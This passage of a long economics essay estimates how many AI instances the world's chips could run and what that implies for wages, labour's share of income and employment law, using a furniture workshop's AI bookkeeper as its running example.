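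| Compute per instance | Instances on 10^21 FLOP/s | Instances on 4 × 10^22 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP/s (a brain) | 1 million | 40 million |
| 10^13 FLOP/s (a language model) | 100 million | 4 billion |

The stock has grown since then. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports 2.6-fold growth in a year, which would bring the stock to about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

The bottom row is too optimistic because it assumes that chips always run at full speed and that agents only write. Agents mostly read, and they must keep what they read in memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) corrects both assumptions. It calculates how fast Nvidia's newest chips, which made up about 40% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, could run Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that uses 32 billion weights per token. Epoch AI adjusted the calculation to fit 111 test runs, in which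 chips reached about 65% of their advertised arithmetic speed and 30% of their memory speed.

If each request has 8,000 tokens to read and 1,000 to write, the chips could write 20 billion tokens a second, enough for 400 million instances writing at 50 tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens to read, the chips could write only 500 million tokens a second, enough for 10 million instances. Dividing the chips' advertised speed by the model's needs would give about 13 billion instances.

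The lowest figure is probably too pessimistic, since Epoch AI assumes every request is processed from scratch, while real agents reuse text they have already processed. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that allows this reuse. The test replays recorded programming sessions of up to 200 turns and counts how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that Nvidia's GB300 racks served 91,507 agents per megawatt of chip power, each writing 20 tokens a second. A data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips alone. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, which could run about 87 million such agents if all of it were used for these racks.

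An employer cares more about hours of finished work than about instances. The workshop's agent wrote 50,000 tokens for each hour of bookkeeping and read 20 times as many. In the closest case that Epoch AI modelled, with 25 tokens read for each one written, the chips could write 6 billion tokens a second. That is enough for about 3.8 trillion hours of bookkeeping a year, as much as 1.9 billion people would do working 2,000 hours each. Today's models can't do most of that work to a professional's standard. If meeting that standard took a hundred times as many tokens, the same chips could do the work of only 19 million people.

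The existing stock of chips could be ample or far too small, depending on how much an AI has to read and write to do a professional's job properly. Nobody knows that amount yet, and it matters more than the exact number of chips.

The home machine shows what would happen if the answer turned out to be low. In constant use, it costs about 32 cents an hour and does nearly four hours' worth of bookkeeping, for which a bookkeeper would charge around $150. If the work were good enough, people would buy more cards until the gap closed. Card prices would rise a lot if factories couldn't keep up with demand, and bookkeepers' pay would do most of the adjusting if they could. (The economist Pascual Restrepo builds his model of wages on this comparison between a worker and the compute that could replace them.)

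### Several hundred million copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, estimated that whoever creates the first human-level AI could use the computing power that went into creating it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

A copy that needs 10^14 operations a second uses about 3 × 10^21 in a year. If a very large training run took 10^30 operations, the same amount of compute would run about 300 million copies for a year.

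No known training run has come close to that size. Our World in Data's highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, for GPT-6 Astra. That much compute would run only 300,000 copies for a year, a thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. If each copy needed 10^13 operations a second instead, it would run three million. The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, and at that rate the largest run would reach 10^30 operations in a little under five years. His estimate therefore fits better with a human-level AI that arrives in the 2030s, after enormous training runs, than with one that arrives next year.

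A smaller model has an even lower ratio. Training the workshop's model may have taken as much compute as 45 trillion tokens of use. An hour of bookkeeping takes about 1.05 million tokens, so the same compute would cover 43 million hours of bookkeeping, a year's work for about 21,000 bookkeepers. That is still a large return on one training run, but it is far too little labor to amount to a second population.

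Karnofsky also assumes that the developer can afford to use the same amount of compute again. A company that rented its chips may have spent all its money on training. But investors who paid for a speculative project would probably pay at least as much again once it had worked, so this objection seems weaker than the one about the size of the training run. If the weights are open, the developer's budget matters less, because others can run copies on their own chips.

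### Why cheaper AI may need more chips

Better software might end a shortage of compute. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. If an hour of bookkeeping needed a tenth of the compute, the same chips could do ten times as much bookkeeping.

Total use of compute would fall only if people bought less than ten times as much work. The workshop has eight hours of bookkeeping a week, and its owner has no use for 80. But at a few cents an hour, the owner might have an agent compare every supplier's prices each morning, write a separate estimate for every enquiry and work out the profit on each chair. Economists call this extra demand a rebound. In the classic case, William Stanley Jevons noticed that more efficient steam engines had led nineteenth-century Britain to burn more coal.

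So far, demand for AI has behaved like demand for coal. The number of tokens Google processes has grown about tenfold a year, and so has the estimated total for all providers. Epoch AI estimated that the supply of tokens from a model of fixed size grew 3.4-fold a year. At those rates, a tenfold surplus of supply would disappear in about two years. Epoch later found that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, faster than the chips' raw arithmetic capacity but still well short of tenfold.

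Prices are better evidence than token counts, since a token from a small model takes much less compute than one from a large model. The hourly price of renting a graphics processor rose by about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI, even though each processor could do more useful work than before. Anthropic lowered customers' usage limits at busy times and rewarded them for working at quieter ones. Better models also brought in new customers during those months, so the rebound effect can't explain the whole price rise. But the rise shows that large gains in efficiency don't necessarily make chips cheaper to rent.

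A future compute shortage could affect some users more than others. Epoch AI expects companies to reserve the largest models for work that justifies a high price, such as programming, while everyone else moves to smaller models that improve quickly. If so, the workshop would keep its AI bookkeeper but might not be able to afford a good AI patent lawyer.

### Chips, memory and power

If a chip could earn back its price within weeks, as in Shulman's example, buyers could easily raise the money for more, so the supply of chips would limit how many they could buy.

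Factories make an AI chip by joining a processor to stacks of very fast memory, a step called advanced packaging. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, packaging and memory, rather than processors, held back production in 2025. Most advanced AI chips come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. It planned to put as much as $56 billion into expansion in 2026, but its customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

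Finished chips also need buildings and electricity. The investor Tomasz Tunguz has collected remarks by technology executives about shortages. In October 2025, Microsoft's Satya Nadella worried about having chips in stock with nowhere to plug them in. Four months later, Intel's chief executive expected no relief before 2028. These executives have reasons to talk up demand, but Nadella's remark is somewhat more credible because it doesn't flatter Microsoft.

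Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. This spending can't keep growing much faster than the economy for many years unless AI speeds up economic growth. Human-level AI might do that, but new chip factories would still take years to build.

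Demand from data centres has contributed to a memory shortage that also affects people buying home computers. The same few companies make the fast memory for AI chips and the ordinary memory for home computers, and they can't quickly build factories to make more of both. Technology blogger Martin Alderson reports that DDR5-5200, a common type of computer memory, cost $110 in May 2025 and $415 in December.

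An extra $305 for memory, spread over four years, adds about 18 cents to the workshop's $3.65 cost for each hour of bookkeeping, which it can afford. But an owner who wants to run GLM-5.2 needs 372 gigabytes of memory and pays the higher price for all of it.

The shortage arose while AI could do only part of a professional's work. If a model that ran on a gaming card could do all of it, the card would be worth far more than its present price, and companies buying thousands would bid against individuals buying one. People who already owned a card would benefit, but home AI might become more expensive for everyone else as it improved.

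### When something else runs out first

Compute is the binding constraint only while another instance of the AI would have profitable work to do. Suppose a joiner's workshop sells a table for $1,000, of which $150 pays for bookkeeping, selling and design. If AI did that desk work for free, the price could fall by at most $150, to $850. The joiner would still take as long to make each table, so running a hundred more instances wouldn't produce any more tables.

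Experiments can be just as slow. If a cell culture takes a week to grow, a laboratory with a million instances still waits a week for the result, although it may choose better experiments. Computer experiments are faster but need compute, and they made up most of the agents' costs in METR's speedrun test. Permits depend on officials and waiting periods, and agents that can write applications for free could make the queue longer. Customers can be scarce too. The product manager in Hangzhou built four products that nobody wanted.

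If any of these is scarcer than compute, chips lose much of their value. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay with Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Philip Trammell compares the owners of AI to people who own the oases in a desert. They earn a great deal while water is scarce. If they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, they have far more water to sell, but the price falls so far that their total income drops. Similarly, if some important goods still needed people, spending on AI would level off and workers' share of income could even rise.

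Trammell and Patel don't expect this to last, because they think robots will eventually do the physical work too. Until then, compute will probably be the binding constraint in only some kinds of work. Unlike a furniture workshop, software and mathematics can absorb huge numbers of AI instances, because a computer can check the results.

### One graphics card and a million chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the best-known AI developers, rent nearly all their chips. Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year to use one data centre and part of another.

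The table compares some of the largest holdings at the end of 2025 with the workshop's RTX 5090, which does 8-bit arithmetic at about a fifth of the speed of an H100. The estimates for individual companies are rough.

| Who | Owns or rents | H100-equivalents | The same in RTX 5090s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Owns | 5 million | 25 million |
| Meta | Owns | 2.3 million | 11.5 million |
| OpenAI | Rents | 1.7 million | 8.5 million |
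| Anthropic | Rents | at least 1 million | at least 5 million |
| The workshop | Owns | 0.2 | 1 |

Epoch AI counts only dedicated AI chips, not gaming cards, and there seems to be no good estimate of the computing power in people's homes. If ten million households each bought a $6,000 computer like the workshop's, they would together own two million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Meta has, at a total cost of $60 billion.

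Buyers of a home machine would pay less per unit of compute than a large company does. Amazon's data centre for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost $35 billion and has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. That is $50,000 per H100 equivalent, compared with $30,000 for the home machine.

The household's main disadvantage is that its machine sits idle most of the time. The workshop's bookkeeping takes 416 sessions of 16 minutes, so the card works for only 111 of the year's 8,760 hours. Ten million such cards would do as much work as about 130,000 in constant use. A data centre keeps its chips busy by sharing them among customers around the world. Owners could rent out their idle cards over the internet, but this would suit only small models and work that isn't confidential.

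The largest users' share of compute may also grow. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 40% in two and a half years and 80% in five. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, and growth that fast would require spending on chips to keep rising steeply.

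Compute is also spread unequally between countries. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of it has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. A workshop in Kenya can download the same AI bookkeeper as one in Ohio, but Kenya has the compute to run far fewer copies than the United States.

### Would open weights spread the gains?

Open weights do remove one source of power, which is sole control of a human-level model. A company with that control can charge nearly the wage of the worker the model replaces, or refuse to serve a customer it dislikes. If anyone can download an equally good model, sellers of compute have to compete on price, and a customer who loses one supplier can switch to another or buy a machine to run the model. Open models were about four months behind closed ones in early 2026, by Epoch AI's measure, so a company's monopoly on a given level of ability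 might not last long.

This matters in one of the bleaker scenarios for AI's effect on society, which the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho considers unlikely but possible (*The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, 2025). In it, governments desperate for growth and afraid of falling behind rivals give AI companies special legal treatment. The companies use this advantage to buy energy firms, logistics firms and much else. They become partners of the security services, and can then punish a firm or a whole country by cutting off its access to AI.

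Carvalho accepts that this chain depends on how hard it is for competitors to catch up. A country that had downloaded a model would be difficult to cut off if it also had its own chips, but without them it would have nowhere to run the model.

Open weights do much less to answer Carvalho's second argument. Rulers and the rich have always needed other people as workers and soldiers, and he thinks this need helped produce public education and democracy. If AI and robots can do the work and the fighting, those in charge have less reason to keep paying for schools or to start paying everyone a basic income. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call a similar danger the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, in which a government that lives on oil revenue neglects its people because it doesn't need their taxes. Part of their remedy is to put powerful AI in many people's hands. But a home machine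 helps only if its owner can still earn something with it when companies run millions of instances of the same model.

Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about politics but gloomier about wealth, which they expect to concentrate dramatically unless governments act. They point out that people can have power without being needed for production, since they may be able to cause serious trouble, and that a democracy would find it easier to redistribute income once it no longer had to reward hard work. They compare staying powerful without work to staying fit without physical labour, which people now do by going to the gym.

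The argument starts from the fact that tools usually need workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less and workers become more valuable. This has limited inequality in the past. Machines that need no workers can keep earning as their owners buy more of them, and eventually almost all income goes to owners.

Ownership is already very unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If all income came from wealth and everyone's wealth earned the same return, the American figure for income would rise to about 0.75. Trammell and Patel expect it to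 rise further, because the poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in their homes, and a cheap house gains nothing from automation.

After that, the distribution of wealth depends on whether the rich keep earning better returns than everyone else. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an essay from Laine's blog, No Set Gauge, in which everyone has equally good AI investment advisers, so all fortunes grow at the same rate and people keep their places in the ranking for ever. Trammell and Patel think the gap would widen, since the rich save more and can invest in private companies that others can't buy into. Such companies held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a steep tax on capital that many countries would have to adopt together.

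The economist Brian Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that AI capital loses value quickly, because next year's model makes this year's worth less, and investors have to earn enough to cover the loss. He also thinks an economy with no need for labour is an extreme case. Before an economy reaches that point, he argues, workers benefit from having more capital to work with, so a tax on capital would hurt them.

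Chips lose value quickly. If the world's stock grows 2.6-fold a year, an owner who buys nothing new has only 38% of their original share after one year and 15% after two. An owner therefore can't buy a dominant share once and live off it for generations. But the five largest owners raised their share between 2024 and 2025 by continuing to buy, and a family with one graphics card can't buy at that pace. Rapid depreciation seems more likely to favour owners who can afford to keep buying than to spread ownership.

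Open weights would help ordinary people most if compute were plentiful, because hardware would be cheap, the model would be free, and most of the benefit would go to users. If compute were scarce, the same free model would raise the value of every chip, and most of the gain would go to the companies that own the chips. Ordinary people could share in that gain by investing in those companies, but 42% of Americans held no shares in 2022.

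The workshop's owner might not mind how many chips Google has, since one card is more than enough to run the AI that does the books. The bigger worry is that many of the workshop's customers buy furniture with wages from desk jobs, which AI could take over.

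## What would happen to wages and to workers' share of income?

What workers can afford depends mainly on their pay. Economists also watch labour's share, the part of national income that people receive for working rather than for owning capital. Pay and labour's share can move in opposite directions. If national income grew tenfold while labour's share fell from 60% to 12%, workers would still earn twice as much in total.

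### Pay that rises and then falls

Hanson's growth model shows how machines could raise wages for a long time and then lower them. In the model, the economy is a range of jobs that either a person or a computer can do. The jobs complement each other, so a computer that plans how to cut timber makes the joiner's time more valuable. As computers get cheaper, they first take over the jobs where people have the smallest advantage over them, then move on to jobs where that advantage is larger.

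In this model, wages follow a simple rule:

wage = a constant × output per person × share of jobs that people still do

While computers do few jobs, the share of jobs left to people hardly changes and pay rises with output. Later that share shrinks quickly. In one of Hanson's examples, computer prices halve every two years, output per person grows by 22% a year, and people's advantage over computers is three times as large in a job three-quarters of the way along the range as in a job a quarter of the way along. Computers then go from doing a quarter of the jobs to three-quarters in four years. Output per person more than doubles, but people have only a third as many kinds of job left, so wages end up about a quarter lower.

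If people's advantage over machines eventually stops growing from one job to the next, wages fall about as fast as computer prices. At Hanson's rate, a bookkeeper's $40 an hour would fall to $20 after two years and $1.25 after ten. Wages could fall below what a person needs to live on, because a competing machine may cost less than that to run. The economy would double every 18 months instead of every 16 years, so anyone who owned a steady share of the machines would get much richer.

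Wages fare better if customers insist on having people do certain jobs, perhaps because being served by a human carries status. In one case Hanson models, human labour receives 5% of output because of such jobs, compared with 25% before the machines. The economy then doubles every 27 months, and wages grow nearly as fast. If labour's share fell from 25% to 5% overnight, wages would fall by four-fifths and take between five and six years to recover.

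It is hard to say how many jobs of this kind exist. In the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss a Jewish ceremony in which the parents of a firstborn son pay five silver coins to a member of the priestly family. Benzell thought AI could never take over the priest's role, but Fradkin found it easy to imagine a virtual priest.

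### A wage measured in compute

Hanson took the falling price of computers as given, while *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) works out the value of compute from what it can produce. Restrepo is a Yale economist and a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

He starts from artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute. This includes physical work, which computers would do by controlling machines, so he assumes much more than a good AI bookkeeper. He also assumes that the world's compute keeps growing without limit. For each kind of work:

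work done = hours people work + (compute used ÷ compute needed for an hour's worth)

The workshop's graphics card takes about 16 minutes to do an hour's worth of bookkeeping. Eight hours of card time plus ten hours of a bookkeeper's time would therefore produce 40 hours' worth.

In *Discussion*, a formal comment on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that compute can't replace athletes, because spectators pay to watch humans struggle. But they think the economy could keep growing without automating sport, so this exception matters little for his main results.

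Restrepo makes a similar distinction himself. Bottleneck work is work that the economy needs more and more of as it grows, or else its price rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, advancing science and feeding people. Supplementary work is work that can stay at the same level while everything else grows, without becoming extremely expensive. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics. (Fradkin dislikes the word "bottleneck", because most people use it for a small step that AI can't do, such as supplying a bank account number. In Restrepo's sense, work can be a bottleneck even if AI does it perfectly.)

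AI eventually does at least part of all bottleneck work. If only people could do some essential job, the amount of that work would stay fixed while the rest of the economy grew, and its price would rise until it became worthwhile to use compute instead. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, because so many of them are available to do it that their pay is too low to justify using compute.

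Before AGI, compute and labour multiply each other's value. Design software helps a joiner make more tables, but without a joiner it makes none. Once AI can do all the bottleneck work, they simply add up:

output = value of a unit of compute × (total compute + compute that could replace the workers)

This version leaves out supplementary work that only people do, which adds a limited amount. A worker now contributes as much as the compute that could do the same job, and competition sets pay accordingly:

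highest wage = compute needed to replace the worker × price of compute

The table applies this to the bookkeeper and a patent lawyer, assuming that the card would need four hours to do one hour of the lawyer's work.

| Price of an hour on the card | Most a bookkeeper can earn per hour | Most a patent lawyer can earn per hour |
|---|---|---|
| $0.32 | $0.09 | $1.28 |
| $15 | $4 | $60 |
| $150 | $40 | $600 |

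The lowest price is the cost of owning and running the card in constant use. The highest is what the card would earn if bookkeeping still paid $40 an hour. The lawyer earns 15 times as much as the bookkeeper in every row because AI needs 15 times as much compute to do the lawyer's work, regardless of how hard people find it. If the bookkeeper were also good at calming angry customers, and AI needed two hours of card time to do an hour of that work, the bookkeeper would earn more by switching to it.

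Better software lowers the highest wage. If a new model did the same bookkeeping in four minutes, the bookkeeper's figures would fall to a quarter of those in the table unless compute became more valuable. Restrepo assumes that the compute needed for each kind of work eventually stops falling, but it may fall a long way first. Thompson and colleagues report that between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have.

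### A gradual change or a sudden one?

Restrepo describes two paths to this economy. Suppose a bookkeeper enters invoices, closes the monthly accounts and deals with tax inspectors. Suppose also that AI needs the least compute to enter invoices and the most to deal with inspectors.

If compute is the binding constraint, software for all three tasks may exist long before it is worth running. AI takes over the invoices first. The bookkeeper's pay falls for a while as their work shifts to the other two tasks, and can then rise again. AI starts dealing with inspectors only once the bookkeeper's pay has risen to what the compute would cost, so pay doesn't suddenly drop. Total wages across the economy rise throughout.

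If algorithms are the binding constraint, there is plenty of compute but no software that can do the job. AI takes over each task as soon as a capable model appears. Until then, the bookkeeper may earn a large premium for dealing with inspectors, because this is the one part of the job that people still have to do. Suppose the premium has pushed pay up to $100 an hour. If a new model can do an hour of this work in an hour on a card that costs $15 an hour, the bookkeeper's pay immediately falls to $15.

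In a world where capable AI already runs on home machines, the sudden transition seems more likely for work that can run on computers people already own. The workshop's card spends only 111 hours a year on bookkeeping, so its owner has enough compute but lacks a model that can do the work unsupervised. When one comes out, thousands of workshops could download it in the same week without buying any hardware.

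Work that needs the largest models or very long reasoning is closer to the gradual case. The same is true of work for which most people would first have to buy a card, because a rush of buyers would raise card prices. Bookkeepers' pay could fall suddenly, while patent lawyers could have years to adjust. Thompson and colleagues also expect a mixture, with compute limiting some tasks and ability limiting others.

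Even the sudden version may take longer in practice, since employers have to learn to trust the software and someone has to check its work. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that employing people for tasks computer vision can already do would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automating those tasks halved every year. AI bookkeeping should spread faster than that if copying the model costs nothing.

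### How small could labour's share get?

The wage limit also puts a limit on labour's share of income:

labour's share ≤ compute that could replace all workers ÷ (that compute + total compute)

The world's AI chips could do about 4 × 10^22 operations a second at the end of 2025, and their total capacity has been growing 2.6-fold a year. The table shows what would happen if AI could do every job and that growth continued, assuming the world has four billion workers.

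| Compute needed to replace one worker | Limit on labour's share with the 2025 stock | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP/s (a brain) | 99% | 46% | 0.7% |
| 10^13 FLOP/s (a language model) | 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |

AI can't do every job yet, so the 2025 column doesn't describe the actual economy, where workers receive roughly 60% of income, according to Benzell. The later columns depend on growth that may not last. According to Thompson and colleagues, yearly gains in microprocessor performance per dollar slowed from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013, although graphics chips kept improving for longer. They want future models to include where the compute comes from and who pays for it, which Restrepo's model leaves out.

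Restrepo's result is that labour's share of income approaches zero in the very long run. Benzell, who had Restrepo on his dissertation committee, thinks there is at least a 90% chance that the share will fall a great deal within a century of AGI, perhaps to between 5% and 20%. He gives it less than a 10% chance of falling below 1%.

### Would workers as a group be worse off?

Restrepo concludes that total wages would never fall below their level before AGI, even as labour's share of income vanished. He imagines a thousand typical workers moving to an island without AI and working exactly as people did before AGI. They would produce as much as they used to earn. If they were earning less than that in the AI economy, moving them would raise total output, and in a competitive market somebody would already have moved them. So they must be earning at least as much as before.

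In the wage table, if AI needs very little compute to replace an average worker, the price of compute has to be high enough to offset the small quantity. This works in Restrepo's model because doubling all the compute and labour doubles output, so the price of compute settles above zero. Individual groups can still lose. For example, bookkeepers might take a large pay cut while others gain more than the bookkeepers lose.

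The argument assumes that the islanders need nothing except each other's work, but a joiner, for example, also needs timber, saws and somewhere to work. Restrepo accepts that his reasoning fails if output also depends on another scarce input, because the islanders would have to compete with the AI economy for it. Benzell illustrates the same objection with a forest. In theory, anyone can make a living by cutting wood there, but a powerful AI might already have used the wood.

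Restrepo answers that AI would also help increase the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he says, the total of wages and income from land and other scarce inputs would still rise, and people own those inputs too. But someone who owns none of them, such as a bookkeeper who rents a flat, would not receive the income they generate.

Thompson and colleagues also question Restrepo's choice to compare full automation with an economy that has none, since today's economy is already partly automated. Moving from partial to full automation could hurt workers even if moving from none to full helped them. They point out that wages have tended to fall when automation took over the most expert parts of a job. They also doubt that workers would continue to receive the full value of what they add if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power. Restrepo's result is good evidence that AGI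 needn't make workers poorer, but weaker evidence that it won't, because the result depends on leaving out land, materials and politics.

### Could wages fall below the cost of living?

Barnett (2025) focuses on those scarce inputs in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, a newsletter article for Epoch AI. The article also assumes that AI can do every kind of work, including physical work and any new jobs that people invent. Adding AI is then like adding workers, and each extra worker produces less if the other inputs don't grow as fast, which economists call diminishing returns.

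A standard formula shows how it works. The exponents here are only an illustration, and each one is also that input's share of income:

output = technology × labour^0.6 × capital^0.3 × land^0.1

The next table shows what happens to a wage of $40 an hour if technology stays the same. Where land doesn't limit output, its exponent is added to capital's.

| What grows | Wage if land doesn't limit output | Wage if land limits output |
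|---|---|---|
| 10 times the workers, same capital | $16 | $16 |
| 10 times the workers and capital | $40 | $32 |
| 1,000 times the workers and capital | $40 | $20 |
| 1 million times the workers and capital | $40 | $10 |

The top row shows Barnett's short-run worry. The number of AI workers could grow as fast as factories can make chips, while doubling a country's railways takes many years. Wages would fall until other capital caught up. The other rows show where he and Restrepo disagree. Restrepo's model resembles the middle column, where workers and capital can keep growing indefinitely without wages falling. Barnett expects the long run to resemble the right-hand column, because nobody can make more land.

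Better technology can make up for scarce land, but in this example it would have to improve by about 7% each time the numbers of workers and machines doubled. Barnett thinks AI could speed up innovation enough to keep wages steady or rising for many years, but not forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation runs out, scarce land will push wages down if the numbers of workers and machines keep growing.

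The example also suggests that the wait could be very long. If land receives a tenth of income and technology doesn't improve, cutting the wage from $40 to $2 would take about ten trillion times as many workers and machines. But those wages measure how much workers can buy of goods in general, and growing food takes land, which would become much more expensive relative to wages. With a thousand times as many workers and machines, the wage would be about $20 an hour, which might still buy plenty of gadgets but would rent only a thousandth as much farmland. That would matter only if AI competed for farmland on a huge scale, which data centres don't do at present.

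Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125. The 2125 estimate depends on assumptions about the limits of technology that nobody can test now, while the 2045 estimate depends more on how fast AI multiplies compared with everything else. Both estimates are about wages rather than welfare, and he is broadly optimistic that people could live well on investments, government support or charity.

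A reply in the newsletter Roots of Progress argues that AI is better described as capital, which has usually raised wages, than as extra labour. Power looms and shipping containers also replaced workers, but the new machines needed operators, lower prices increased demand, and new industries hired people. The reply predicts that AI will replace people unevenly, with call-centre staff going soon and doctors much later, because doctors need licences, medicine has little tolerance for mistakes, and patients want human contact. Other people would move up to managing AI, then to running companies, and finally to overseeing the whole economy in something like the way a board oversees a company.

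Calling AI capital doesn't settle what would happen to wages. Power looms, like Trammell and Patel's hammers, needed workers, but an AI that does an entire job, including any new job that comes along, doesn't. The history of machinery is therefore a good guide for as long as AI does only parts of jobs, and Barnett's argument applies once it does whole ones. The reply also dismisses worries about wages at the physical limits of technology, since people by then would have everything they needed. Barnett could accept much of that. Both expect people to rely less on wages eventually, so it matters who owns the machines and how governments tax and share the income.

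### Why comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage

A common reassurance is that people will always have work because of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI instance can enter 60 invoices or write 6 letters to customers who haven't paid, while a person can enter 10 invoices or write 3 letters. The AI is better at both tasks. But the AI could enter ten invoices in the time it takes to write a letter, while the person could enter only about three. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in letters, and a business that needs both tasks done gets more done by having the person write letters and leaving the invoices to the AI.

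So there is a job for the person at some wage. But the AI could write the same three letters in half an hour, so no employer would pay the person more than the cost of half an hour of AI time. If an hour of AI costs $60, the person can earn up to $30 an hour. If it costs 32 cents, the person can earn up to 16 cents an hour. This is Restrepo's wage limit again, and comparative advantage doesn't determine the price of compute. In practice, even the job isn't certain, because heating the person's workspace may cost more than 16 cents an hour.

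*on comparative advantage and agi*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares people with horses. People still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer than before cars. Likewise, no economic law guarantees that there will be as many jobs as people who want them, or that those jobs will pay more than some minimum. The Roots of Progress reply agrees with Barnett on this point, but is optimistic about wages because of growth and new industries.

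### Jobs and pay in late 2026

The US lost a net 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of about 90,000, according to CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Yet unemployment dipped to 4%, partly because 178,000 people left the labour force. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker says that job growth averaged 47,000 a month over three months, which most estimates suggest is enough to keep unemployment from rising when there is almost no net immigration. One month's figure is also unreliable. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) shows that the government has since cut its estimate of September's gain from 60,000 jobs to 3,000.

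The most direct figures on AI come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs and counts the job cuts employers announce. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) reports that employers blamed AI for 20,992 job cuts in November, which was 28% of that month's total and more than 16 times the number in October. In the year through November, they blamed AI for 142,393 cuts, which was 21% of the total and 160% more than in the same period of 2025.

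Those 142,393 planned cuts equal about 2% of the 6.9 million unemployed Americans, and fewer than one job in a thousand. A figure that can grow 16-fold in a month probably depends on a few large announcements. It also relies on the reasons employers give, and they may cite AI because it sounds better to investors than falling sales. But the count misses companies that use AI and don't replace people who leave.

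Employers announced 692,510 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, down 41% from a year earlier, while hiring plans rose 36% (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*). But a 92% fall in government cuts accounts for more than half of the decline, so the total is weak evidence of AI's effect either way. CFi.CN reports that, in several studies, AI has not yet caused mass unemployment, although it has affected people early in their careers more than others.

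Pay is a better test of these models than unemployment. In Hanson's and Restrepo's models, wages adjust until there is work for everyone, so pay could collapse while unemployment stayed at 4%. Average hourly earnings were $38.10 in November, up 3.0% from a year earlier, after a 3.5% rise the year before, according to ABA Banking Journal (2025). Consumer prices rose 3.8% in the year to October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). An hour's pay therefore buys roughly 0.8% less than it did a year ago.

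These figures also roughly indicate whether labour's share rose or fell. If the prices of everything Americans produce rose about as fast as consumer prices, and output per hour didn't fall, labour's share fell. With no change in output per hour, a share of 60% would have fallen to about 59.5%, and any productivity gain would have made the drop larger. But ordinary inflation can also lower labour's share when wages are slow to catch up, and a national average can't separate that from the effects of AI.

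The figures aren't evidence against the pessimists either. The steepest falls in these models come when AI can do nearly all jobs, which it can't yet. In Hanson's model, wages rise until computers do a large share of the work, so even strong pay growth in 2026 would have been compatible with a later collapse.

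## Where would employment law and taxation stop working?

Employment law sets minimum terms for people who work for others, and governments collect much of their revenue from what those people earn. An AI instance isn't a person, so the law treats it as equipment. Its owner owes it no wage, rest or notice, and governments collect no income tax on its work. A business can therefore legally avoid most rules about employees by employing fewer people.

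### What employment law takes for granted

Rules on working hours are designed for workers who get tired. Under the US Fair Labor Standards Act, most hourly employees earn one and a half times their normal rate for hours beyond 40 a week. If that applied to an AI instance running for all 168 hours of a week, its owner would owe 232 hours' pay at the normal rate. Lawmakers intended the overtime premium partly to make employers hire more people instead of overworking the ones they had. An employer who can start an AI instance needn't do either, and the premium on human overtime becomes another reason to give the extra work to AI.

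A minimum wage can raise pay without reducing employment if employers have been paying people less than their work is worth, but it can't raise what the work is worth. In Restrepo's model, the cost of compute might limit a bookkeeper's pay to $4 an hour. An employer who had to pay the American federal minimum of $7.25 would use the compute instead. Abolishing the minimum wage wouldn't help much, because few Americans could live on $4 an hour.

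Employees can also quit. When an experienced bookkeeper leaves, the furniture workshop loses her knowledge of its customers and has to train someone else, so the owner has a reason to treat her well. An owner who keeps copies of an AI instance's files and notes can restart it within minutes.

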